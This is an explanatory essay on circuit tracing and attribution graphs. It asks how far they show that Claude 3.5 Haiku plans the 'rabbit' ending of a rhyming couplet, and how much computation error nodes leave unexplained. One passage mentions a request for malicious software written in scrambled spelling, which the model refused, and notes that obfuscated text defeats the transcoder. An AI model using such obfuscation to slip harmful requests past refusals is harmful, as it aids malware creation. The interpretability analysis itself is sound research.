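# How far circuit tracing can show that a language model plans: unexplained computation and evidence from single prompts

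## What is circuit tracing, and what would count as planning?

Circuit tracing is a method for describing the internal steps a language model takes to produce its next word. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published it in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. From a case study of a rhyming couplet, the researchers concluded that the model had picked candidate rhyme words before it began the second line. This is surprising at first, because such models learn by predicting one next word at a time. How well circuit tracing supports the conclusion depends on how the method works and what "planning" means.

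### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, word fragments, punctuation marks and special characters such as the newline. It takes in a sequence of tokens and produces one more. To write longer text, it adds each new token to the sequence and repeats the process.

Every token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed code for that token. Each layer of the model then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running total of the embedding and the layers' contributions is called the residual stream. After the final layer, the model compares the last position's vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and the logits determine how probable each token is as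 the next one.

Each layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it takes a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones, and the weights make up the attention pattern. At the start of a couplet's second line, for instance, attention might give a large weight to the last word of the first line. The MLP works within a single position. It consists of many neurons, each of which multiplies the vector's entries by its own weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, so that, roughly, the neuron is active only when the sum is high enough. Before each part, the model normalizes the vector by dividing it by a measure of its size.

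Attention never uses later positions, because the later text does not exist yet. If anything at the newline represents the word that will end the next line, the model has computed it ahead of time.

### From neurons to features

Reading a model's computation neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons that also help represent other concepts.

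Researchers get around this by training a second network to re-express the model's activity in different units. This network has far more units than the vector has entries, often 32 times as many or more according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library for this kind of work. Training also pushes the network to keep nearly all of its units at zero on any given token. Because there are so many units and so few are active at once, each can specialize, and many turn out to match a concept that a person can name. These units are called features. To label one, a researcher looks at the texts on which it is most active and at the vocabulary tokens whose logits it raises or lowers. For example, a feature that is active on the word "rabbit" in many kinds of text is labeled "rabbit". The label is a person's interpretation of the examples,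 sometimes made with help from another language model.

### How researchers build the graph

The auxiliary network in Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A transcoder learns to imitate MLPs: it receives what an MLP receives and tries to produce what the MLP produces, by way of sparse features. In a CLT each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP output at that layer and at all later ones. In words, the two steps are:

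feature activities at a layer = JumpReLU(encoder weights × residual stream at that layer)

imitated MLP output at a layer = sum, over this layer and all earlier ones, of (decoder weights × feature activities)

JumpReLU returns zero for any value below a threshold and leaves higher values unchanged. Training minimizes the squared difference between the imitated and true MLP outputs, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off as a feature's activity grows, so it depends mostly on how many features are active and much less on how strongly. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a CLT with 30 million features. A simpler design, the per-layer transcoder, imitates each MLP separately, and much of the later work on openly available models uses it.

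The replacement model is the original model with the CLT in place of its MLPs. It keeps the original attention layers but uses the CLT's features to approximate the MLPs' outputs. Errors in this approximation carry from lower layers into higher ones, so the replacement model does not always produce the same next token as the original.

To correct the CLT's errors on a particular prompt, the researchers run the original model on that prompt and record its internal values. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's imitation of it. They also hold the attention patterns and normalization divisors constant at their recorded values. This produces the local replacement model, whose output equals the original's exactly on this prompt. It is local because another prompt would need other corrections and attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues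 compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. Matching the original's output does not guarantee that the replacement model uses the same mechanisms. Mechanistic faithfulness is the further property that it also responds to disturbances as the original would.

From the local replacement model comes the attribution graph, which describes how the model reached one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the candidate output tokens, and the correction terms, which appear as error nodes with no inputs and no interpretation. An edge runs from a source *s* to a target *t*, and where the source is a feature the edge has the weight

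A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source feature is on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for a rhyme sound has activity 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "rabbit" feature. It contributes 2. If a second feature with activity 3 and a connection of −0.2 contributes −0.6, and nothing else feeds in, the "rabbit" feature receives 1.4, and it becomes active if 1.4 is above its threshold.

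These contributions add up only if the computation between features is linear, which it isn't in an ordinary transformer. The MLP neurons are nonlinear, but the CLT's features now replace them. Attention is nonlinear because its weights depend on the vectors being combined, but fixing the attention pattern makes it a weighted sum with constant weights. Normalization is nonlinear because it divides each vector by a number that depends on that vector, but fixing the divisor makes it multiplication by a constant. The connection w(s→t) is then a sum over all the linear routes from source to target, whether straight up the residual stream or across positions through attention. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph shows what attention carried from one position to another but not why the model attended where it did.

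Even a short prompt can yield a graph with millions of edges, so the next step is to prune it. The algorithm takes the absolute size of every edge, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and adds up each node's influence on the output along paths of every length. It keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80 percent of the total influence, and then, among the edges left between them, those that carry about 98 percent of the influence. Ameisen and colleagues chose these cut-offs by hand to make the graphs readable while keeping the important paths. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold.

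That can still leave hundreds of nodes. Researchers then group features that play the same role on this prompt into supernodes. In a prompt that asks for an acronym, for instance, three features might respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the three go into one supernode. Researchers do this grouping by hand and rely on judgment. The tidy diagrams in published case studies show supernodes, not single features.

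The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by steering. They set a feature or a whole supernode to zero, to the negative of its normal activity, or to several times that activity. They then calculate how this would change the imitated MLP output, insert that change into a run of the original model, and observe the effect on other features and the next token. They can also suppress one feature and raise another in its place. If the graph has a strong path from a "rabbit" feature at the newline to the final word, then suppressing the feature there should make "rabbit" less likely several words later.

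### Planning and improvisation

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses the same couplet to distinguish two ways a model could write the second line. It could improvise, producing each token from the text so far and choosing a rhyming word such as "rabbit" or "habit" only when it reaches the last word. Or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing the other words so that the line can end with it.

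We can't tell from the finished line whether the model planned or improvised. An improvising model may happen to write a line that "rabbit" completes well, particularly if it has seen a lot of verse. It could also keep track of the required sound throughout the line but use it only to choose the final word. Planning and improvising differ in when the later word starts to matter and which other words it affects, so we have to look inside the model to distinguish them.

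Three research groups have defined planning in broadly similar ways. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require the model to have an internal representation of a word or concept that has two effects. It must cause the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write a context in which the word fits (backward planning). Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, use the same two terms and call planning implicit when the plan exists only in the model's internal activity. Explicit planning appears in the output, as when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

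The definitions differ on what the model has to represent. Maar and colleagues accept a property of the coming word, such as the family of words it rhymes with, while Nainani and colleagues require the particular token. A model that represents "something ending in *-ight*" throughout a line, with that representation influencing the wording, would meet the first definition but might not meet the second. None of the definitions requires the model to weigh alternatives or be aware of anything. They concern cause and effect between internal activity and text, which is much less than people often mean when they say that someone has a plan.

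### Four claims and the evidence for each

The statement that a model plans can stand for any of four claims, each stronger than the one before. For the couplet they are:

1. At the newline, the model represents the word that will end the next line.
2. That representation affects whether the word appears.
3. The representation also shapes the words in between.
4. The model does this across prompts, and not just on the one under study.

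To test whether a model represents a future word, researchers try to read that word from the model's internal activity before the model outputs it. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the later word from the vector at the newline, or look for an active feature whose label matches the word. Nainani and colleagues check whether the later word is among the tokens that a feature most directly promotes. They exclude words that already occur in the prompt, because a feature for such a word may reflect only its earlier appearance. Finding the later word in these ways is weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, though the task requires no planning. Probes can also detect information that the model never uses.

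Researchers have to intervene on the representation to show that it affects the outcome. Suppressing "rabbit" at the newline should make the line less likely to end in "rabbit", and replacing it with "green" should produce lines that end in "green". They have to intervene in the original model, because the graph's edges describe the replacement model. It also helps to steer random features as a comparison, in case any disturbance of that size would have stopped the model from producing the word.

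A representation can pass this test without influencing the words that lead up to its target. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation there would stop "Austin" from appearing. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the choice of "an" over "a" depends on a noun that the model has not yet written. This is about the smallest case in which a later word could shape an earlier one.

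To test the third claim, researchers therefore need to change the representation, let the model write the line again, and examine the words before the last one. Nainani and colleagues suppress a feature and check whether the next token changes, at least one token between it and the target changes, and the target disappears. The other two groups also require the words in between to suit the target. This matters because a strong push on a model's activity can scramble a line without making its words lead to the target. Maar and colleagues test for suitability by taking a finished second line, removing its last word, hiding the first line, and having the model fill the gap. If the line was built toward a rhyme, the model should fill the gap with words that have that rhyme more often than chance.

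The fourth claim is about prevalence, the share of prompts on which the model really plans, and no single graph bears on it directly. In a joint overview by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Measuring prevalence requires a set of prompts chosen before anyone knows which will give a clean result, a fixed rule for what counts as planning, and a count that includes the failures. Claiming more than a skill at couplets would also require several kinds of task.

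However, a large sample does not make up for a weak test. Finding future words in a model's activity on a thousand prompts would establish the first claim broadly but leave open whether the model had planned on any of them. One well-tested couplet could establish the third claim and disprove the view that language models never plan, but it would provide almost no evidence of how often they do.

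## What was found in the rabbit couplet?

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:", then the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a newline. Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced a graph back from "rabbit" and found important parts of it on the newline, before the model had written any of the six words that precede "rabbit". They had expected the graph to show improvisation, in which features for the rhyme and the subject matter would jointly raise the logit of "rabbit" at the end of the line, and nothing earlier would represent the word.

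### The path from "grab it" to "rabbit"

The path begins at the end of the first line, where features active on "it" feed a group of features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". The rhyme features feed features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", which are active on the newline. From there, positive edges run to features at the last position before the output, which raise the logit of "rabbit". The full graph also contains groups of features that promote earlier sounds in the candidate words, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" and "habit" share with "grab". This helps explain why these two words come up out of the many English words that end in "-it".

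The word features on the newline are the evidence for the first of the four claims, that the model represents the future word. For their steering tests, the researchers also used a "green" feature from another poem, which they describe as active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Such a feature usually responds to a word already in the text, but in the couplet a "rabbit" feature is active although "rabbit" occurs nowhere in the prompt. This is somewhat better evidence than a successful probe, because researchers train a probe on the prediction in question, whereas the transcoder learned its features by imitating MLPs on general text. But the activity alone doesn't show why the feature is active or whether the model uses it.

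### Steering the last word

To test the graph, the researchers steered features on the newline in the original model. They suppressed the features for the planned words and for the rhyme, injected other planned words and rhymes, and measured the probability of the last word. At this stage they left the six words in between, "His hunger was like a starving", as the model had written them. The interventions strongly affected the last word, which supports the second claim. Although those six words suit a rabbit very well, the ending also depended directly on the newline.

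The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token position in turn, recording the probability that the model would predict a different last word. Only the intervention at the newline had an effect.

Injecting "green" is the more informative half of this intervention. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on the newline, so there was no activity to suppress at other positions. Injecting "green" just before the last word had no visible effect, though it should have worked at least as well there as on the newline if the model chose its ending at the last moment.

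Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, separates three things that such a sweep might establish: that the effect is concentrated at one position, that this position is the newline, and that the newline holds a representation of the planned word before the line begins. The first is compatible with improvisation. In sweeps on four open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, Jacopin found a single effective position each time, but it was nearly always the final token of the prompt, next to the output. Random features also had their largest effect there, though a much smaller one. A sharp peak is therefore easy to get, because steering toward a word has the most effect just before the model produces its next token. The result in Claude is interesting because the peak was six words earlier, and steering at the position next to the output had no effect. Jacopin points out that the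 original paper gives no steering strength, so it is unclear how strong the steering was at the positions where it had no effect.

### Steering the words in between

The important experiment for the third claim concerns the word "like", which the model outputs after "His hunger was". The researchers traced a second graph back from that output and found the same "rabbit" features on the newline. These features promote a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a".

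The couplet's first line is about a man, so the easiest way to bring in a rabbit is to compare him or his hunger to one. "Habit" needs no comparison, because hunger can be a habit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the wording changed to suit "habit", as in the example Maar and colleagues give, "His hunger was a powerful habit".

If the model improvised the line and used a stored rhyme only for the last word, it would write "like a starving" with or without the "rabbit" features. The change at "like", three words before the rhyme, counts against that account. The experiment supports the claim that activity in the "rabbit" features on the newline makes a comparison more likely later in the line. This claim is more modest than Lindsey and colleagues' description of the model as reasoning backward from its target, but it meets the definitions of planning if the comparison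 helps the line end in "rabbit".

In the last set of experiments, the researchers applied their interventions and let the model rewrite the whole second line. They drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word occurred, and printed example lines for the most likely words. The lines changed in structure and ended in words that matched the interventions.

This also supports the third claim, but less firmly than it might seem, because a good improviser would also write lines that lead naturally to their last words. We need to know whether the steered lines make their new endings easier to reach than the original line does. Hanna and Ameisen tested this in other models by removing the last words from the original and steered lines, then having the model complete both while steering it toward the new rhyme. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, steering changed the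 rhyme, but the model reached the new rhyme about as accurately from the original words as from the steered ones. So steering can change an ending without producing a line that prepares for it. The experiment on "like" partly addresses this concern for Claude, but it covers only one word of one line.

None of these tests addresses the fourth claim, that the model plans in general. The researchers based that claim on planned-word features they found in about half of the poems they investigated and on an injection test on 25 poems.

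### Is it only that carrots suggest rabbits?

Carrots and rabbits often occur together in text, so the "rabbit" features may be active on the newline just because the first line mentions a carrot. The couplet may then end in "rabbit" because rabbits have become one of its topics. This would also explain why suppressing the features makes "rabbit" less likely. It might even explain some of the effect on "like", since having rabbits as a topic could lead the model to write a comparison with one.

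The "habit" features are harder to explain this way. Habits have nothing to do with carrots, and the word's obvious link to "rabbit" is its sound. In the graph, both candidates also trace back to rhyme features.

The location of the "rabbit" features also fits poorly with the association reading. If "carrot" had set off a topic, the features for that topic should become active at "carrot" or soon after and stay active for a while. Lindsey and colleagues did find many features in their graphs that were active across neighboring tokens and seemed to keep the representation of the context steady. But the "rabbit" features were active only on the newline, just before the next line of verse.

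Injecting "green" into Claude put the word at the end of the line, where a rhyme would go. If the intervention had merely changed the topic, we'd expect something green to appear somewhere in the line, with no particular reason for the word to come last. One of Jacopin's experiments suggests what simply promoting a word can do. The prompt ended at a newline, so Gemma 2 2B had a whole line to write, and Jacopin injected "around" on the newline while suppressing the natural rhyme. The model put "around" first in 703 of 720 sampled lines, and the intervention did not redirect the rhyme. The comparison is loose because Jacopin selected features by the words they directly promote, and such features may tend to produce their word immediately.

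Association probably still plays a part. Both "rabbit" and "habit" fit the rhyme, and the carrot is the obvious reason for the model to choose "rabbit". Replacing the carrot with a wallet while keeping "grab it" would test this. But the definitions of planning don't restrict how a model arrives at its target. If association picks "rabbit" and the model then builds the line toward it, the model has planned. Association is a rival explanation only if it accounts for the whole effect, and I don't think it can account for "habit", the location and the placement of "green" together.

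Lindsey and colleagues take the active features for "rabbit" and "habit" as a sign that the model considers alternatives. But the two features could also amount to an uncertain prediction of the ending, much as the logits spread probability over many possible next tokens. The experiments on the couplet don't distinguish these interpretations, and a model can meet the definitions of planning under either one.

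### Is the newline only a place of storage?

On another reading, the newline holds information useful for later tokens, but that information doesn't steer the line toward a goal. This reading has some support from tasks unrelated to verse, where Lindsey and colleagues often found important information on newlines, periods and other punctuation. In their study of refusals, for instance, features for a harmful request were often active on the newlines after it. A newline may simply be a convenient place to collect information from earlier text.

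The information might even go unused. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, note that if a model attends strongly from the newline to the rhyme word, the newline's vector will contain information about the rhyme whether or not any later computation uses it. That seems to happen in many open models. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the newline's activity. But when Ma and Rui replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme. The others continued to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. For Claude, the suppression and injection tests show that the model did use the information in this couplet.

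In a stronger version, the model can use the stored information, but only when it reaches the last word. This explains the "rabbit" and "habit" features on the newline, why suppressing them changes the last word, and the results of the sweep over positions. It doesn't explain why suppressing "rabbit" changes the wording at "like".

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Before the couplet was studied, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two explanations for why a next-word predictor would store anything useful for later, in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position that doesn't help to predict the next token but may help with later ones. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that are best for predicting the next token also happen to be useful at later positions, and the model computes nothing specifically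 for those positions.

Pre-caching can arise because of how training assigns credit. A model uses the same weights at every position, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss (the prediction error) summed over the whole sequence. Write θ(i) for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ(j) for the loss at position j. The gradient, which tells training how to adjust the weights, is then

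total gradient = sum over all i and all j ≥ i of ∂ℓ(j)/∂θ(i)

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. The terms with j > i change the computation at an earlier position to improve a later prediction, which encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained models without the j > i terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions through attention, but training never rewards an earlier position for being useful to a later one. The difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

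The first experiment used an artificial task on which pre-caching should help. At each position the model receives a random number x, and usually it only has to return that number. With probability p, it must return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers instead. Computing each sine when its number arrives and storing it helps a great deal. With p at 0.01, a stored value has about a 90 percent chance of never being needed, but an ordinary two-layer transformer still learned to store the values. Its normalized loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic transformer. Always answering zero would score 1.26. So ordinary training can produce preparation that looks deliberate, even when it is rarely needed.

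On natural text the difference was small. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture, the myopic model had a loss of 3.40 and the ordinary model 3.28. A model that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also trained a model solely to predict the next token while reading the stored activity of a frozen ordinary model. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that the ordinary model gives up little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in models of this size. In the Pythia family of open models, they found that pre-caching became more important as size increased from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

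But an average over general text is weak evidence about couplets. Very few tokens in such text are newlines before a rhyming line, so a model could pre-cache heavily on them with little effect on its overall loss.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third source of such features, circuit sharing. Because the model uses the same weights at every position, a feature that training develops for one position can appear at others where it has no immediate use. They also found a much larger gap in loss between myopic and ordinary models, 3.29 against 2.53, in tiny models trained on children's stories. Probes recovered syntactic features about equally well from both, so simple syntax does not explain the gap.

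In Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues removed features one at a time and divided each removal's effect on later predictions by its effect on the next one. A high ratio suggests that the feature is there for later tokens. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens several steps ahead, and features with high ratios contributed less to it than features with low ratios. The researchers regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, the account that future tokens are predictable from a model's activity because predictions at different positions need similar features. This is another reason not to infer planning from a successful probe.

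How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation on a prompt carries about each token it later produces. With text from a formal grammar, the information mostly concerned the next few tokens. In a path-finding task, the amount of information stayed comparatively high for tokens farther away. Preparing for later tokens can compete with predicting the next one, because the same vector has to serve both purposes. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) treats this as a design problem and proposes a transformer with a separate slot for predicting the next token.

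Neither pre-caching nor breadcrumbs is the same as planning. A model that stored the sound "-abbit" on the newline and used it only to choose the last word would be pre-caching, but the third claim wouldn't be true of it. A plan could also begin as breadcrumbs. People who write verse choose their words to reach a rhyme, so a good guess at the rhyme word can help predict the first word of the line as well as the last. Training on the next token alone could then reward a model for representing "rabbit" on the newline.

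The breadcrumbs explanation is compatible with every result on the couplet, including the change at "like". It concerns how training put the "rabbit" features on the newline, whereas the steering experiments concern what those features do once they are active. The ratio that Rofin and colleagues used could help separate breadcrumbs from pre-caching for this prompt. The test would be to suppress "rabbit" on the newline and compare the change in the model's prediction of "His", the next word, with the changes at "like" and at the end of the line. If the prediction of "His" hardly changed, that would favor pre-caching.

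## How much of the computation does an attribution graph leave unexplained?

The published diagram of the couplet shows a short route from the rhyme in the first line, through "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline, to the last word of the second line. Claude's computation was far larger, and parts of it are lost at every stage between the model and the diagram. The transcoder doesn't fully reproduce the MLPs, pruning discards weak nodes, and researchers draw only some of the nodes that remain. Their labels simplify what each feature responds to, and inactive features never enter the graph. Some of these losses are easy to reverse. Anyone with the full graph can relax the pruning cut-off to see what it removed, but they would need a better transcoder to see inside an error node, which holds the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce.

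### How closely the transcoder imitates the model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a small 18-layer research model. They tested whether the replacement model, run without any corrections, had the same most likely next token as the original. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, the two matched on 50 percent of the prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original model predicts the right token with less than 80 percent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. Errors can also build up, because a mistake in one layer alters the inputs to later layers, and the CLT wasn't trained on such altered inputs. We can't infer from this result how often a replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku would match the original.

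Reconstruction error is a more direct measure of the imitation. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define a common version of it, the fraction of variance unexplained. At each layer it is

unexplained variance = average of |true MLP output − imitated output|² ÷ average of |true MLP output − its mean|²

and the overall figure is the average over layers. A perfect imitation would score 0, and always guessing the mean output would score 1. Ameisen and colleagues give a normalized error of about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model, with 88 features active per token on average. For Haiku, with 30 million features and an average of 235 active, the error was 21.7 percent.

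If its error was normalized in the same way, the largest CLT for Haiku leaves 21.7% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs unexplained. This measure uses squared lengths, so the error vector is typically almost half as long as the MLP output's departure from its mean (the square root of 0.217 is about 0.47).

### What an error node hides

The local replacement model makes up for this shortfall with error nodes. As with other sources, the graph shows how strongly each error node feeds into each feature and output. But it doesn't show how the original MLP computed the missing part of its output from the residual stream at its position.

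Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "rabbit" feature on the newline receives 1.0 from a rhyme feature and 1.0 from error nodes. Half of its input then comes from the rhyme feature. The other half might depend on the rhyme too, or on the carrot, or on the heading that specifies a couplet, and we couldn't determine which from the graph. The error is also a constant in the local replacement model, so removing the rhyme feature would leave it unchanged. The original MLP would compute a new output, which is one reason the two models can respond differently to steering.

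The average error for a model can be a poor guide to the error on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt that asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling and irregular capitals, which the model refused. They found features related to refusal at the start of the assistant's turn, but couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They think the transcoder does badly on such text because it is so unlike typical prompts. A couplet in plain English is far more ordinary, so the error there is probably smaller.

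Later planning studies that use these graphs have the same limitation. Hanna and Ameisen, who worked with openly available models, also add the transcoders' errors as nodes without inputs and prune with the same cut-offs.

### Scoring a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much error nodes matter for a given output. Both use the same rescaled edges as pruning, and the strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. Every path traced backward from the output ends at a prompt token or an error node, because only those have no inputs. All of the influence on the output therefore comes from either prompt tokens or error nodes.

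- The **replacement score** is the share of that influence that comes from prompt tokens, along paths that pass only through features.
- The **completeness score** looks at one step at a time. For each node with inputs, it takes the share of the input that does not come from error nodes, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

Take an invented graph in which the output draws 0.8 of its input from one feature and 0.2 from error. The feature in turn draws half of its input from prompt tokens and half from error. The output counts with weight 1 and the feature with weight 0.8, its influence on the output:

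replacement = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.8) = 0.67

Completeness is higher because the feature counts as an explanation of the output even though half of its own input is unexplained. The gap is larger for longer paths. If 20 percent of every node's input came from error, completeness would be 0.80 for a path of any length, but replacement would be 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

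Ameisen and colleagues give two example graphs for a prompt that ends in "telephone". With the 10-million-feature CLT, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With per-layer transcoders of the same total size, completeness was nearly the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of the drop in replacement. On another prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, because a single CLT feature can take the place of a chain of similar features in successive layers.

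Which score matters for planning depends on the claim. If the claim is that the first line's rhyme led to "rabbit" at the end of the second, it involves a path with several steps, so the replacement score is the relevant one. For a single step, such as the "rabbit" features promoting a comparison, completeness is more relevant.

Lindsey and colleagues report neither the replacement score nor the completeness score in their account of the couplet. We can't estimate these scores from Haiku's reconstruction error, because a higher error doesn't reliably mean lower scores. The best CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, leaves 27 percent of the variance unexplained, more than twice the figure for Anthropic's 18-layer model. Yet its graphs for 100 prompts had an average replacement score of 0.617 and an average completeness score of 0.902, no worse than the scores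 of the "telephone" graph.

A high score does not show that a graph's computation is understood. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, note that a graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons would have a replacement score of 1. It would have no error nodes, but its neurons would be no easier to interpret. A low score can also exaggerate the problem. If one error node adds 3 to a feature and another subtracts 3, their effects cancel, but the scores use absolute values and count an influence of 6. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses both scores to measure sufficiency and uses interventions to test whether individual edges are accurate.

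### From the full graph to the diagram

To measure the cost of pruning, Ameisen and colleagues recalculated the scores with discarded nodes counted as errors. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, they compared four cut-offs:

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Completeness | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

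At the default setting, 30 percent of the influence-weighted input comes from error nodes or from nodes that pruning removed. Raising completeness to 0.87 takes more than four times as many nodes. Pruning is therefore most likely to preserve a mechanism that runs through a few strong features, as the mechanism for the planned word in the couplet seems to. If a model spread its representation of a planned word over many features with weak effects, pruning could remove most of them even though their combined effect was large.

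The diagram shows only part of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output their diagrams account for, because the diagrams omit features that are necessary but uninteresting. In an addition problem, for instance, many features represent little more than the fact that the text is mathematical. A couplet might have similar features, which represent that the text is verse or that a noun is due. Leaving these out makes sense if we want to know why the model chose "rabbit" over "habit", since they would probably promote both words. But without them, we can't use the diagram to work out how much of the total influence on "rabbit" passes through the newline. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

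*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes an automatic way to select and group features, and it adapts both scores to the simplified graph by counting only grouped features as explained. The same calculation would show how much of the computation the boxes in the rabbit diagram cover. The result would depend on a judgment about whether the necessary but uninteresting features belong in the explanation.

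### Coarse labels

A feature counts as explained in these scores whether or not its label is right, and labels are easy to get wrong. In studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, but from the example texts they first took it to represent any sum ending in 5. They were able to correct the mistake by running the model on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing exactly when the feature was active. The same check isn't possible for verse, because there are too many possible lines to run.

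One feature in the rabbit graph lowers the logit of "rabbit" and raises those of the fragments "ra" and "bit", even though it is typically active just before the word "rabbit". A researcher who looked only at the texts where it is active might mislabel it "say rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that late features of this kind help regulate the model's confidence, but they are not sure.

The label "rabbit" on the planned-word features may also be too narrow. In a test on other poems, the researchers injected a planned "rabbit" into a verse about rain, and Claude wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare". They count this as a success, but "hare" is similar to "rabbit" only in meaning, which suggests that the features represent the animal as well as the word. This difference matters in the original couplet, where only the word "rabbit" supplies the rhyme. Suppressing the features there may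 remove both a planned ending and a topic, and losing either could affect whether the model writes a comparison.

The labels are still of some use despite these examples, because the interventions changed the endings roughly as the researchers expected from the labels. That would have been unlikely if a label were badly wrong. But the examples leave it uncertain whether the plan was for a particular token, as Nainani and colleagues require, or for something broader.

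### Features that stay inactive

An attribution graph also omits features that affect the output by being inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude that represent being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. This suppression is part of why Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan instead of declining. But the suppressed features are inactive, so they don't appear in an ordinary attribution graph. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about a known person, such as Jordan, with prompts about an unknown person, such as "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active on at least one prompt in each pair.

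The completeness and replacement scores don't measure this loss. They measure shares of the input to active nodes, and an inactive feature contributes nothing to that input, so a graph could have perfect scores and still omit the suppression that determined the outcome.

The couplet's graph shows "rabbit" and "habit", the candidates that remained active on the newline. If the model also ruled out other rhyme words, their features would have been inactive, and the graph would not show what suppressed them. Knowing which words it rejected would help show whether Claude weighs alternatives or merely has an uncertain prediction of the ending. Comparing the original prompt with the version that replaces the carrot with a wallet might reveal some of these words, because the model may choose a word there that it rejected in favor of "rabbit" in the original.

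### Is the missing part noise?

Ameisen and colleagues call the computation that their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) miss "dark matter". They attribute it partly to the size of the CLTs, which can't have a feature for every concept the model might know. If they are right, the errors contain concepts that a larger CLT would represent as features, so we can't ignore them as random noise with no effect on the output.

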